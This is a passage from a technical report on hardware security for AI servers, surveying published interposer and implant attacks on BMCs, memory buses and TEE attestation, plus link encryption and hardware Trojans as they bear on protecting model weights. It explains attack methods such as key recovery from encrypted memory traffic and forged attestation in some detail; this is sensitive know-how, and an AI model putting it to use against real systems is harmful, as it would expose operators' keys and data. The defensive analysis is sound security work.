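But Hudson's attack, as demonstrated, doesn't change signed code. Asked about signing after the talk, Hudson said it "solves a lot of the issues" but would not stop this attack. The manufacturer cannot sign the settings area because the BMC's owner has to be able to change it. Manufacturers also make mistakes in their firmware checks. *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026) recounts how researchers bypassed Supermicro's validation of BMC firmware and then bypassed the fix.

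Some servers have a separate protection chip that verifies the flash contents and relays every read between the flash and the BMC. An implant between that chip and the BMC could still change the data after verification. NCC Group's *Leapfrogging PFR Implementations* warns that such chips can themselves have the flaw of checking data once and then reading it again.

| Implant | With a signature check at startup | A more direct defense |
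| --- | --- | --- |
| Hudson's resistor replacement | Cannot change signed code, but can still add files to unsigned settings | A BMC that never runs scripts from its settings area |
| Elkins's chip, or one on a BMC console | Still works | A console password, with no password recovery over the same wire |
| FitzPatrick's debug-port implants | Still work | Locking the port at the factory |
| FitzPatrick's false disk controller | Still works | Limits on which memory a device can reach |
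| FitzPatrick's relay implant | Still works | Physical inspection |
| Kudelski Security's network-card implant | Still works | Encrypted traffic, and logging outside the server |
| Bosch and Hudson's flash switch | Worked until Intel's fix | Running only the copy that was checked |

### From the laboratory to a working server

Hudson's two-contact design would have to draw its power from the data wire, while the prototype's external logic chip presumably had its own supply. More contacts would make the implant easy to power and allow arbitrary changes, but would require altering the board in other ways. With only two contacts, an attacker with the right soldering iron could make the swap in seconds, which would suit someone who intercepts a shipment.

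Reliability matters more for a BMC than for a laptop because a BMC seldom restarts. If each attempt has a one-in-eight chance of success, an attacker has only about an even chance of getting in within five restarts. A state could surely improve on the prototype, but nobody has shown publicly by how much.

The researchers also didn't try to hide their implants. Elkins's chip was visible, and the others mostly used development boards or loose wires. Mayersen quotes Elkins saying that someone with a budget of hundreds of millions "has been doing this for a while". That may well be true, but a $192 demonstration isn't evidence for it.

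Remote control is also a problem for the attacker. A firewall is designed to connect to outside networks, but NVIDIA advises operators to keep BMCs on an isolated management network. Hudson's demonstration ended with a script running on the BMC and did not get data out of a monitored data center. The BMC might not need its own outside connection, though, because the attacker could rent space on the same server. Hudson cited earlier work in which control of a server's firmware let one cloud customer read the memory of all the others.

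Counterfeiters have already solved some of these problems in products they sold. In 2019 a company found that some of its Cisco network switches had stopped working after a software upgrade. Janushkevich (2020) examined two of them in *The Fake Cisco* and found that both were counterfeit. One had an extra component wired to a small memory chip on its processor board. The Cisco software stored on that switch had the same hash as the genuine release, so Janushkevich concluded that something had very probably altered it in memory after it loaded. According to TechCentral.ie, the extra circuit exploited a timing flaw in the startup check, and the makers of the second switch had built the same modification into the board.

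Janushkevich found no backdoor and thought the aim was to make money from fakes. But the modification worked in ordinary use and bypassed a check meant to keep counterfeit hardware from running. On the upgraded switch, Cisco's software ran that check properly and the hardware failed it. The company that bought the switches learned they were fake only when it tried to have the broken ones replaced.

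## Experiments with interposers on the memory bus

The implants built between 2016 and 2019 altered firmware or fed commands to a chip. In 2024 and 2025, university researchers attacked the connection between a server's processor and its main memory, and some obtained keys that sign attestation reports.

The experiments targeted trusted execution environments (TEEs), in which a processor encrypts a program's memory so that even the machine's operator should not be able to read it. A TEE also issues a signed report of the software it is running, which a remote customer can check before sending any data. Intel's SGX protects parts of programs, known as enclaves, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines.

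### How an observer builds a dictionary

Main memory sits on plug-in modules, so everything the processor stores there crosses the contacts of a socket. Intel's server processors encrypt these data with AES-XTS, a mode that, according to Intel (2022), typically serves for disks and other block storage. For each 16-byte block *P*, the processor computes

*C* = *E*(*P* ⊕ *T*) ⊕ *T*

where *E* is the AES cipher with a secret key and ⊕ combines two values bit by bit. *T* is a value called the tweak, which the processor gets by encrypting the block's physical address with another key. Because of the tweak, the same data look different at two different addresses. But nothing in the formula changes from one write to the next. As long as the keys stay the same, the same data at the same address always give the same ciphertext.

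Suppose a program writes the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3 in turn to one address when it starts, and its source code is public. An observer on the bus sees four ciphertexts, *w*, *x*, *y* and *z*, and knows which number each one stands for. Later the program takes a secret key two bits at a time and writes each piece to the same address. The observer records *y*, *x*, *x*, *z* and matches them to 2, 1, 1, 3, or 10 01 01 11 in binary. This reveals eight bits of the key without breaking AES.

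The method works only on blocks with few possible values. Sixteen random bytes can take 2¹²⁸ values, too many for a useful dictionary. Intel (2026) describes the weakness in a technical paper on its memory protections and suggests that programs mix a new random value into sensitive data at every write, which takes extra storage. Mixing in a random value only once just makes the dictionary larger.

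Intel's earlier SGX for desktop computers did not have this problem, because its tweak changed with every write. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that Intel gave up this stronger design on servers to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for limiting the damage from physical attacks, reports that Intel has since discontinued the desktop version, partly for performance reasons.

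### Two addresses for the same memory

Server memory encryption also lacks freshness, the guarantee that data read back are the latest version. Some Intel servers can store an integrity code with each 64-byte line of memory. Intel's list of the code's inputs includes the ciphertext and the tweak but no counter, so an old line with its old code still passes the integrity check.

Exploiting this requires writing to protected memory, which the processor prevents the operator's software from doing. In *BadRAM*, De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues (2025) described a way around this restriction that cost about $10, which they had first disclosed in December 2024. Every memory module carries a small chip that stores the module's size. The team rewrote the chip's data to report a larger size than the module had. The extra addresses had no memory of their own and led to locations that already had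 an address. The processor protects a location under its proper address, but the operator can reach it through the duplicate, called an alias. The operator can use the alias to save an encrypted page and put it back later, and the processor will accept it.

De Meulemeester and colleagues used aliases to fake SEV-SNP's attestation and needed access to the module only once. AMD acknowledges in *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* that if a module's size chip is unlocked, an attacker with full control of the operating system can rewrite it without opening the case. AMD rated the flaw as medium severity and released firmware for its third- and fourth-generation EPYC processors that looks for aliases at startup. It also added a bit to the attestation report that indicates to the verifier that the search has finished since the last reset and found no aliases. TDX and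 the server version of SGX already searched for aliases, according to *Rogue Memory*, the BadRAM team's website.

In 2025 the same team got past these searches with an attack called Battering RAM. It uses an active interposer, which can change traffic as well as read it. The interposer is a small circuit that fits between a DDR4 memory module and its socket. KU Leuven, where several of the researchers work, says it costs less than 50 euros. During startup the interposer passes the address signals through unchanged, so the firmware finds no aliases. Afterwards it starts redirecting some addresses. AMD's new bit would still indicate that there are no aliases, because there were none when the firmware set it.

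The consequences are especially bad for SGX on servers, where Intel encrypts all SGX memory with one key. A ciphertext copied from a victim's enclave therefore decrypts correctly if the attacker places it at the same address in their own enclave.

### Reading keys off the bus

A passive interposer reads traffic on the memory bus without altering it, and for years the equipment for this seemed too expensive for most attackers. In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2019) recorded the traffic of an SGX machine and drew conclusions from the addresses, which the processor doesn't encrypt. Chuang and colleagues cite a cost of around $170,000 for that setup. They also note that companies running TEE-based services had argued that physical attacks need a controlled laboratory and expensive equipment.

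The WireTap attack, published in October 2025 by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, targeted an Intel server with DDR4 memory and cost less than $1,000. According to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, the team built the interposer from second-hand electronics and extracted the key that an SGX machine uses to sign its attestation reports. The test-equipment maker Keysight (2025) explains that the team slowed the memory so that a logic analyzer, an instrument that records digital signals, could capture the encrypted traffic.

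Later that month, Chuang and colleagues, from the same two universities, disclosed TEE.fail. It extends the method to DDR5, the memory in newer servers, again for under $1,000. They assembled the interposer with tweezers and simple soldering irons and connected it to outdated logic analyzers not designed for the purpose. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the affected Intel processors as the fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and the Xeon 6.

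The equipment could watch only one memory channel. To activate SGX or TDX, Intel requires at least eight memory modules, which have sixteen DDR5 channels in total, so the equipment missed most of the traffic. The researchers worked out how the processor distributes addresses over the modules, then altered the operating system's kernel so that the data they wanted traveled over the channel they were watching. Because the processor's cache keeps recently used data inside the chip, they flushed it repeatedly to force the data onto the bus. They also controlled the enclave's execution closely enough to start recording at the right moment.

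The attack targeted the Provisioning Certification Enclave, a program signed by Intel that holds the processor's identity key. The enclave uses this key to certify a second enclave, which signs the attestation reports. SGX and TDX both rely on the Provisioning Certification Enclave, so one stolen identity key undermines both.

To sign something, the enclave picks a random number *k* and multiplies a point on an elliptic curve by it. The usual shortcut is to calculate a table of small multiples first, then go through *k* a few bits at a time and fetch the matching entry. Chuang and colleagues built a dictionary of the encrypted table entries. Each time the enclave fetched one, they looked it up and learned a few more bits of *k*. The rest is arithmetic. In the ECDSA signature scheme, a signature contains two numbers, *r* and *s*, with

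*s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *rd*) mod *n*

where *h* is a hash of the message, *d* the private key and *n* a public constant. Anyone who knows *k* can solve for *d*. That is why the researchers needed to watch only a single signing operation.

The attack also worked on AMD's Zen 5 processors, where the team extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, running inside a protected virtual machine. OpenSSL's code was constant-time, meaning it was designed so that its running time reveals nothing about the key, but the ciphertexts still revealed the key. AMD had added a feature that hides encrypted memory from the software that manages the virtual machines, but the feature does not stop a device on the memory bus from reading it.

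### Forged reports and a borrowed GPU

Chuang and colleagues took identity keys from Intel machines with the status "UpToDate", Intel's label for a fully trusted machine. They used such a key to certify an attestation key they had made themselves. They could then sign a report describing any software they liked, on a computer with no protection, and the certificates still led back to Intel.

NVIDIA's protection for GPUs depends on attestation of the server's processor. In the NVIDIA white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, Nertney (2023) explains that the GPU works with a protected virtual machine on that processor. The virtual machine checks the GPU's certificate and measurements and sets up an encrypted session with it. A remote customer who wants to know whether a job is safe therefore relies on the virtual machine to have done this correctly, and the processor's attestation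 is the evidence that the virtual machine runs the expected software.

Chuang and colleagues forged that evidence, then presented a GPU attestation from a different computer as their own. They tried this with dstack, a Phala Network toolkit for running software inside TDX, using two applications, a Jupyter notebook host and a front end to a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while the work ran without any TEE protection.

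The signed GPU report came from a genuine, unaltered GPU in another machine and described that GPU correctly. The attack used no key stolen from NVIDIA. It is an instance of the relay problem that Parno described for TPMs in 2008, and the forged processor report removes the check that should have caught it.

Like Hudson's replacement resistor, an interposer never appears on a verifier's list of devices. But Hudson's implant compromised only the server it was in. An identity key taken from one server lets the attacker forge reports for any number of computers elsewhere, until Intel revokes its certificate. The forged reports are also indistinguishable from honest ones, so a verifier that learns of the theft can no longer rely on anything the key has signed. (Interposers are not the only way to get such keys. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers extracted the secret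 behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors with software alone.)

If an AI developer's system releases the decryption key for model weights to any machine with a valid report, it will also release the key to a machine with a forged one. The researchers did something similar to Secret Network, a blockchain whose participating machines all keep the same master key inside SGX, though they didn't try it with model weights. They took one machine's private key directly from its enclave and used it to obtain the master key. They didn't need Intel's identity key to do this, so better protection of the attestation enclave would not have stopped them.

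### What the chip makers exclude

Intel responded to TEE.fail by saying that the research does not change its earlier position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. In its 2026 technical paper, Intel states that its encryption keeps data confidential from physical attackers only if they see the ciphertext only once, as when someone pulls out the memory after a shutdown. The encryption does not prevent replay, with or without the integrity code. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that no update to existing processors could change the encryption engine.

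AMD also plans no mitigation for Battering RAM (*SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, 2025) or TEE.fail (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). Both AMD bulletins cite the published SEV-SNP threat model, which excludes such attacks.

NVIDIA's position is less clear, because Nertney's white paper puts "sophisticated" physical attacks out of scope but "basic" ones in scope. One of its stated goals is that interposers on PCI Express and DDR memory cannot leak data or code. The H100 protects PCI Express traffic well. It encrypts everything that enters or leaves it in a mode that changes with every message, so repeated data look different each time and replayed messages fail. For the server's DDR memory, NVIDIA relies on encryption from two processor makers, neither of which promises to stop interposers from leaking data or code. The white paper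 dates from July 2023, before any of these attacks.

The exclusion makes sense if the customer trusts whoever runs the data center. Intel and AMD designed server TEEs for guarded buildings, and large cloud companies guard theirs well, according to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), an Ars Technica article. Chuang and colleagues object that many customers use TEEs so that they don't have to trust the operator. Some blockchain networks admit any machine with a valid report, wherever it is. "We don't know where the hardware is," Daniel Genkin, one of the researchers, told Ars Technica. The article leaves open whether a government could compel a cloud company to attack its customers' TEEs.

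Since the processors can't be fixed, Chuang and colleagues recommend checking where a machine is, or accepting only individual processors known to be in secure places. Several blockchain projects are adopting these measures. *TEE Anchor*, from September 2026, likewise proposes that an organization endorse its own machines, on the grounds that waiting for a robust hardware fix isn't realistic. Memory encryption that varies with every write would be a more thorough remedy, but only future processors could use it.

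As with TPMs, a frontier AI developer with its own data centers can easily keep such a list. The developer can then reject forged reports that use a key from a machine not on the list. The list doesn't help if the attacker took the key from a listed server, for instance while the server was being shipped to the data center. Against that attack, the developer relies on guards and shipping arrangements for the assurance that attestation was supposed to provide.

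### Access, time and GPU memory

All four attacks require the attacker to control software on the server. They also require physical access to its hardware, except for BadRAM on memory modules whose size-reporting chip is unlocked.

| Attack | What it does to memory traffic | Systems affected | What else the attacker needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadRAM | Creates aliases from startup | AMD EPYC, third and fourth generation | Control of the host's software |
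| Battering RAM | Creates aliases after startup | Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 | Control of the host's software |
| WireTap | Only reads it | Intel servers with DDR4 | A logic analyzer, slowed memory and control over the enclave's execution |
| TEE.fail | Only reads it | Intel and AMD servers with DDR5 | A logic analyzer and an altered kernel |

An outsider who breaks into a data center also needs control of the software, which is a serious obstacle. A dishonest operator already has both physical access and control of the software. So does someone who intercepts a server during shipping, since they can boot it with their own operating system.

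The researchers worked on machines they controlled and had no reason to hide their interposers. Nobody has shown an interposer that stays in a working server for months without anyone noticing, and a logic analyzer wired to a memory socket would be hard to overlook. But stealing a key takes much less time. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, says TEE.fail takes about three minutes. The attacker can then remove the interposer, so a later inspection would find nothing. Battering RAM's small circuit would be easier to leave in place, but the team built it for DDR4, and it needs the attacker's software to use the aliases.

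The experiments also did not target the GPU's own memory. In the H100, the memory chips and the GPU share one package, so there is no socket for an interposer. The GPU decrypts incoming data before processing them, so model weights in use are probably readable inside the package, but an attacker would have to open it to reach them. Outsiders also know less about NVIDIA's protections than about Intel's and AMD's. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) reconstructs the system from scattered documents because only the kernel module is open source, and parts of the paper are informed speculation.

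Model weights pass through the server's main memory on their way to the GPU, but a passive interposer probably could not recover them there. A 16-byte block holds eight 16-bit weights, which have so many possible combinations of values that a dictionary would be nearly useless. The main threat to the weights from a passive interposer is that it could recover the keys that protect them, because the keys are short and the processor handles them in small, repetitive steps.

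## Encrypting links and memory against interposers

Intel once shipped desktop processors with the cryptography that would defeat a memory interposer. Server makers leave part of it out because it takes up memory and slows programs down. The same protection has much less overhead on the links between chips, and newer AI servers can encrypt the traffic to and between their GPUs.

### Secrecy, integrity and freshness

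Secrecy keeps an observer on the wires from learning the data's contents. Integrity lets the receiver detect changes to the data, and freshness lets it detect old copies.

A passive interposer only reads data, so encryption is enough to defeat it if encrypting the same data gives a different result at every write. Server memory encryption doesn't work this way, which is how the TEE.fail attack could recover keys. An active interposer can do damage without decrypting anything. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's protected virtual machines, gives the example of an attacker who overwrites encrypted memory with random bytes, which the processor then decrypts into other random bytes. An integrity check catches this but, like the one on Intel's servers, can still accept old data. Stopping an active interposer therefore takes encryption, an integrity check and protection against replayed data.

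Replayed data can even corrupt attestation. Keysight's *Security Highlight* describes how the Battering RAM team recorded the encrypted launch hash of a legitimate virtual machine on an AMD server, then replayed it while launching a malicious one. The processor decrypted the old hash and signed a report that the malicious machine was genuine.

### A counter for every line of memory

A processor reads and writes memory in lines, typically 64 bytes long. To protect integrity, it can store a message authentication code with each line, a short value that only someone with a secret key can calculate. *SeDA* (2025), a proposed design for AI chips, describes codes calculated from the data, their physical address and a version number. Including the address stops an attacker from moving a valid line somewhere else. The version number is a counter that goes up with every write, so an old line doesn't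 match the current count.

This works only if the attacker can't turn the counter back. The counters would be safest inside the processor, but 1 TiB of memory has 2³⁴ lines, and their 8-byte counters would fill 128 GiB. The processor therefore has to keep most of them in main memory, where an active interposer can restore an old line together with its old code and counter.

The usual answer is a tree of counters with its root on the chip. In an 8-way tree, the processor writes a line like this:

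1. It adds one to the line's counter.
2. It encrypts the line with the counter as one of the inputs, so the same data look different each time.
3. It calculates the line's code from the ciphertext, the address and the counter, and stores it.
4. The counter shares a 64-byte line with seven others. That counter line has a code too, which depends on a counter one level up, so the processor raises the upper counter and recalculates the code.
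5. It repeats step 4 until it reaches the root.

When the processor reads a line of memory, it checks the same codes at each level up the tree of counters. An attacker who replays old data must also replay every counter above it, but can't replay the last one because it is stored on the chip.

The codes add 8 bytes to every 64, or one eighth. The counters add another eighth, the counters above them a sixty-fourth, and so on:

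1/8 + (1/8 + 1/64 + 1/512 + …) = 1/8 + 1/7 ≈ 27%

Each counter line holds eight 7-byte counters, which leaves exactly 8 bytes for the line's code, so the codes on counter lines need no additional space. The total extra storage for 1 TiB of data is about 274 GiB.

Checking the tree also takes time. Each level has an eighth as many lines as the one below, so reducing 2³⁴ lines to one takes 12 levels. If the top line is stored on the chip, one read can require thirteen in the worst case: the data, the line that holds the data's code, and eleven lines of counters. The average is much lower, because the processor can stop at the first counter already in its cache. *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2026) still calls the overhead nontrivial.

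### Why Intel dropped the tree from its servers

Intel's early SGX had such a tree over a region of at most 512 megabytes, for which eight levels are enough. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Intel employees that Intel first published in 2021, explains why the company didn't extend the tree to servers. The protected region grows only in proportion to the number of counters stored on the chip. Adding a level to the tree multiplies the region by eight, but it uses more memory and makes each check longer. Customers had also started to run whole applications inside enclaves, and studies had found that programs using a lot of protected memory slowed down because the tree took up bandwidth. Without the tree, the remaining overhead was a small encryption delay at each access.

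Intel replaced the tree with defenses against software. One spare bit stored with each line records whether SGX wrote it. If ordinary software reads an SGX line through an alias, it gets a fixed value, and if an enclave reads a line that ordinary software wrote, the processor disables SGX. The bit doesn't help when both addresses lie inside the protected region. Johnson and colleagues say no hardware they could add would catch those aliases while the server runs, so firmware checks for them once, at startup, before Battering RAM creates its aliases.

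Researchers are looking for lower-overhead checks for AI chips, which tend to read memory in long, predictable runs. *SeDA* analyzes how a neural network uses memory and chooses a block size to match. It calculates a code for each block, each layer, and the whole model. An 8-byte code for every 4 KiB would add 0.2 percent to storage instead of 12.5 percent. Model weights should be especially easy to protect because they don't change during inference, so a single version number stored on the chip could cover all of them without a tree.

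NVIDIA's GPUs hold data unencrypted in their own memory and rely on the chip package to keep interposers out.

### Keys and counters on a link

Ensuring freshness on a link takes only one counter at each end, rather than the billions that memory needs, because both ends are running chips that can keep count. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, explain how this works between a processor and a GPU. The sender encrypts each message with AES-GCM, which takes a 96-bit number as an extra input and produces an authentication tag. Both ends increase that number after every message. The receiver decrypts with its own count and ignores the sender's, so a replayed message fails authentication.

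Intel's choices reflect this difference. According to Johnson and colleagues, its multi-socket servers encrypt SGX traffic between processors with integrity and replay protection, although the same servers provide neither protection for data in memory. Other traffic between the processors is unencrypted.

The two ends also need a shared key, which SPDM can set up. *A UEFI System with SPDM to Protect Against Unauthorized Device Connections* (De Freitas, Simplicio and colleagues, 2026) describes the exchange. Each side generates a temporary key pair and sends the other its public half. Both then calculate the same secret, which an observer cannot calculate from the public halves alone. The device signs its part of the exchange with its identity key, which lets the processor verify that it shares the secret with a genuine chip. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) found in *Blueprint, Bootstrap,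 and Bridge* that NVIDIA's H100 GPU and its driver then derive separate keys from the secret for different channels.

The setup adds little overhead. De Freitas and colleagues emulated a computer that authenticated every PCI Express and USB device at startup, and measured an average of 13 percent more instructions and 8 percent more processor cycles while the firmware ran.

### Encryption built into PCI Express

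The PCI Express standard has an option called Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE). Circuits at each end of the link encrypt packets with AES-GCM and check them on arrival. The processor's side sends the device its IDE keys over an SPDM session.

IDE protects the link, but a protected virtual machine must still control which devices can access its private memory, and by default none can. Under the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), a device locks its configuration, the virtual machine checks the device's identity and measurements, and the processor then gives the device direct access to that memory. Nertney and Mandakolathur note that both the processor and the GPU must support this, and that any PCI Express switch between them must be able to pass IDE traffic.

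Compute Express Link (CXL), which uses PCI Express wiring to attach extra memory and accelerators, has its own version of IDE with two modes. In containment mode, the receiver holds data back until it has checked the tag. In skid mode, it passes the data on immediately and checks afterwards, which is faster but leaves a brief period in which altered data can take effect. For a CXL memory module, link encryption ends at the module's controller, so only the system's memory encryption, if any, protects against an interposer between that controller and its memory chips.

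The AI servers that researchers benchmarked in mid-2026 did not yet use IDE. Intel has built support for it into its Xeon 6 processors under the name TDX Connect, but customers also need compatible devices and system software. In December 2025, Intel was still expecting the feature's first production release (Intel, 2025). Linux first supported PCI Express link encryption in version 6.19, in February 2026, according to Gu and colleagues.

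NVIDIA's current servers use a bounce buffer instead. Software in the virtual machine encrypts the data and copies them to a shared area of memory, and the GPU fetches and decrypts them. An interposer on the PCI Express wires captures only ciphertext, as it would with IDE, but processor cores have to do the encryption. Gu and colleagues also point out that data travel to the GPU by several separate paths, each with its own mechanism and format, which makes the security of the whole system harder to judge.

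### The flaws found in IDE

On 9 December 2025, the CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification* (2025) disclosed three flaws that Intel employees had found in the standard.

- **Forbidden IDE Reordering.** A receiver can miss the fact that someone has reordered encrypted packets, and so process stale data. AMD's *PCIe Specification Issues* (2025) says that replayed packets can also go unnoticed.
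- **Completion Timeout Redirection.** A chip that has waited too long for a reply can reuse the request's tag number for a new request. A reply with that tag can then reach the wrong recipient.
- **Delayed Posted Redirection.** When a device passes from one virtual machine to another, a write left over from the first can take effect in the second.

All of these result from the standard giving too little guidance on packet order and on which request or owner each packet belongs to, and none of them breaks the AES-GCM encryption itself.

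Intel lists Xeon 6 processors as affected, and AMD believes its EPYC 9005 series may be. CERT Coordination Center lists NVIDIA's products as not affected. Intel and AMD both score each flaw at 1.8 out of 10 for severity, since an attack is complex and requires high privileges. The low scores are reassuring for most servers, but less so for an operator who wants IDE because of interposers, because IDE is meant to protect against an attacker on the bus. The standards body PCI-SIG has drafted a correction that manufacturers can also apply to existing designs. Since IDE is little used, they have a chance to apply the correction before many AI servers depend on the feature.

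### Encryption between GPUs

NVLink, NVIDIA's high-speed link between GPUs, carries much of the traffic when a model is too large for one chip. In the multi-GPU mode of its Hopper generation, NVIDIA left this traffic unencrypted to improve performance. An interposer on the link could therefore read the data directly.

Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts NVLink. It also treats the switch chips between the GPUs as untrusted, according to *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026). A tampered switch chip would therefore carry only ciphertext. But the switches can no longer add up numbers from several GPUs in transit, because they can't read them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) includes encrypted links between accelerators among its proposed requirements.

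NVLink encryption was not available when Blackwell went on sale. In the NVIDIA forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user reports that the links don't appear in a protected eight-GPU machine and is told that support will come in a later release. Another post confirms that the encryption works with the 590 driver. It covers up to eight GPUs in NVIDIA's HGX B200 and B300 systems, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists the newer Rubin platform as supporting confidential computing too.

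The operator has to switch this mode on. On Hopper and Blackwell, it also requires an Intel processor with TDX or an AMD processor with SEV. GB200 racks use NVIDIA's Grace processors, which have neither, so the mode presumably isn't available there. A large training run also spreads over many servers, and the network connections between them need separate encryption.

### What the protection costs

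Verma and Drean work at Tinfoil, which runs AI models in TEEs for its customers. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports similar tests run at Confidential.ai. So everyone who measured the slowdown, along with NVIDIA, has an interest in the technology.

| Measured by | Task and hardware | Effect of turning protection on |
| --- | --- | --- |
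| Asad and Grunseid | Answering queries on four or eight B200 GPUs, adapted software | 1.5–3.6% less output |
| NVIDIA | Answering queries on B300 GPUs, adapted software | 1.0–7.5% less output |
| Verma and Drean | Answering queries on eight B300 GPUs, unadapted software | 49–118% longer wait between tokens |
| Asad and Grunseid | Training on eight B200 GPUs | 10–13% slower |
| Verma and Drean | Fine-tuning on eight B300 GPUs | 21–30% slower |
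| Verma and Drean | Fine-tuning on eight H200 GPUs (Hopper, NVLink unencrypted) | 18–32% slower |

In the worst cases, little of the slowdown comes from the encryption computation itself. Asad and Grunseid found that with protection on, each command from the processor to the GPU took about 16 microseconds instead of 3.5. In a test program that sent 181 commands for every token it generated, protection made each step 2.4 times as long. When they recorded the commands once and replayed them as a single unit, the slowdown fell to 4 percent.

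Protection slows bulk transfers more. On the normal fast path from processor to GPU, Verma and Drean measured 55.7 gigabytes per second without protection and between 4 and 11 with it. The slowdown matters mainly when the server loads a model, and TDISP should remove most of it.

In Asad and Grunseid's tests, NVLink encryption reduced bandwidth by 10 to 18 percent and made small messages take about four times as long. They attribute all of the training slowdown they measured to encrypted traffic between GPUs. But in Verma and Drean's tests, the H200 system slowed down about as much, even though its NVLink was unencrypted, and the extra delay per exchange was nearly the same on both GPU generations. Verma and Drean suspect that the delay comes from firmware that does some bookkeeping before each exchange, which NVIDIA could perhaps speed up.

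An AI developer would thus lose a few percent of its output by protecting the links when serving a model, and roughly 10 to 30 percent when training one. These figures include the overhead of Intel's memory encryption but not that of a counter tree, so fully protecting main memory may reduce output further.

### What encrypted links leave open

The keys for the link to the GPU are held in the server's main memory, inside the protected virtual machine. Gu and colleagues warn that compromising that machine also undermines the GPU's protection. A passive interposer on the memory bus might compromise it without touching PCI Express. The processor's half of the key exchange is a calculation with a short secret, broadly like the signing operation that Chuang and colleagues observed in TEE.fail, although they didn't report trying the attack on a GPU session.

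Even flawless encryption on every wire would leave an attacker several options:

- **A malicious endpoint.** Each chip decrypts what it receives. A hardware Trojan in a GPU or network card gets the data in the clear, and the session that delivers them is perfectly valid.
- **Traffic patterns.** An observer can still see when packets cross a link and how large they are. Gu and colleagues cite earlier work that reconstructed neural networks by watching unencrypted memory and PCI Express traffic, and consider this harder, but not impossible, once the traffic is encrypted. NVIDIA disables the GPU's performance counters in protected mode to reduce leaks of this kind.
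- **Power and analog lines.** An implant on a supply line could measure how much current a chip draws, or disturb the supply as in the Xbox One attack.
- **Sabotage.** An interposer that flips an occasional bit makes the integrity check fail, so the receiver rejects the packet. The data stay safe but the link slows down or stops, and the operator may blame a bad connector. Nertney and Mandakolathur put denial of service outside NVIDIA's threat model.
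- **Stolen identity keys.** De Freitas and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't have the private key, since authentication would otherwise be worthless.

An attacker who steals an identity key still can't decrypt recorded traffic, because the session keys come from temporary secrets that both chips discard. The attacker needs an active interposer in place when the session starts. The interposer poses as the GPU to the processor, opens a second session with the real GPU, and reads everything that passes between them. SPDM also lets the device authenticate the processor, which would expose the second session, but DMTF describes this as optional.

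## Malicious circuits inside genuine chips

Encryption on the wires ends at the chip, and component attestation can't detect malicious circuits inside it. If someone built a hardware Trojan into a network card's main chip before NVIDIA provisioned the card, the Trojan is on the same piece of silicon as the identity key. The card's attestation report is then genuine and accurate, but it contains nothing about the circuits that produced it.

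A chip gets its certificate after fabrication, so the maker certifies whatever the foundry delivered. King, Tucek and colleagues pointed out in *Designing and implementing malicious hardware* (2008) that identifying individual chips prevents swaps in transit, but that attackers can avoid this defence by inserting their circuit earlier in the supply chain.

### Where a Trojan can get in

A chip starts as code in a hardware description language. Software turns the code into a network of standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits such as inverters, and then into a layout that fixes the position of every cell and wire. Most chip companies send the layout to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. They also license whole circuit blocks from outside suppliers.

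| Stage | Who could tamper | Would comparing the die with its final layout expose it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design | An employee, or someone who controls the design software | No, because the layout contains the Trojan |
| Licensed blocks | The supplier of the block | No, for the same reason |
| Foundry | An employee, or someone who alters the files on their way there | Often |
| Packaging | The company that mounts dies in packages | Not if the tampering is an extra die |

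A designer knows what every wire does and can put a Trojan anywhere, whereas an attacker at the foundry has only the layout, cannot move existing parts, and must work out which wires matter. But changes made at the foundry escape the checks that engineers run on a design before sending it off. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* that a single person with access to the files could swap cells, and that the normal production process would carry the change into the silicon.

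Researchers pay less attention to tampering with a chip's packaging, and the best-known Trojan experiments all change the main die. But AI chips already combine several dies in one package, so an extra die might not look out of place.

### A processor with a hidden login

King and colleagues added a Trojan to the Leon3, an open-source processor with about 1.8 million logic gates. The Trojan used 1,341 extra gates, an increase of 0.08 percent. They put the altered processor on a programmable logic chip and ran a complete Linux system on it.

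The attacker sends the machine an unsolicited network packet. The operating system has to inspect the packet before discarding it, which moves the contents through the processor. The Trojan recognizes a particular sequence of bytes and loads the rest of the packet as hidden firmware into a reserved part of the cache. That firmware monitors the login program. When someone types the password "letmein", it makes the password check succeed for any account and then unloads itself.

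The hidden firmware is never in flash, where a root of trust could hash it, and it can also stay off the memory bus. The attacker can send different firmware later, so the circuit doesn't limit them to an attack they planned years earlier. Loading the firmware slows programs because it takes up part of the processor's cache. Programs ran 13 percent slower when King and colleagues left it active throughout. When they loaded it only long enough to log in and steal the password file, the slowdown was almost the same as when an attacker did this with the real password.

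### A random number generator with a secret

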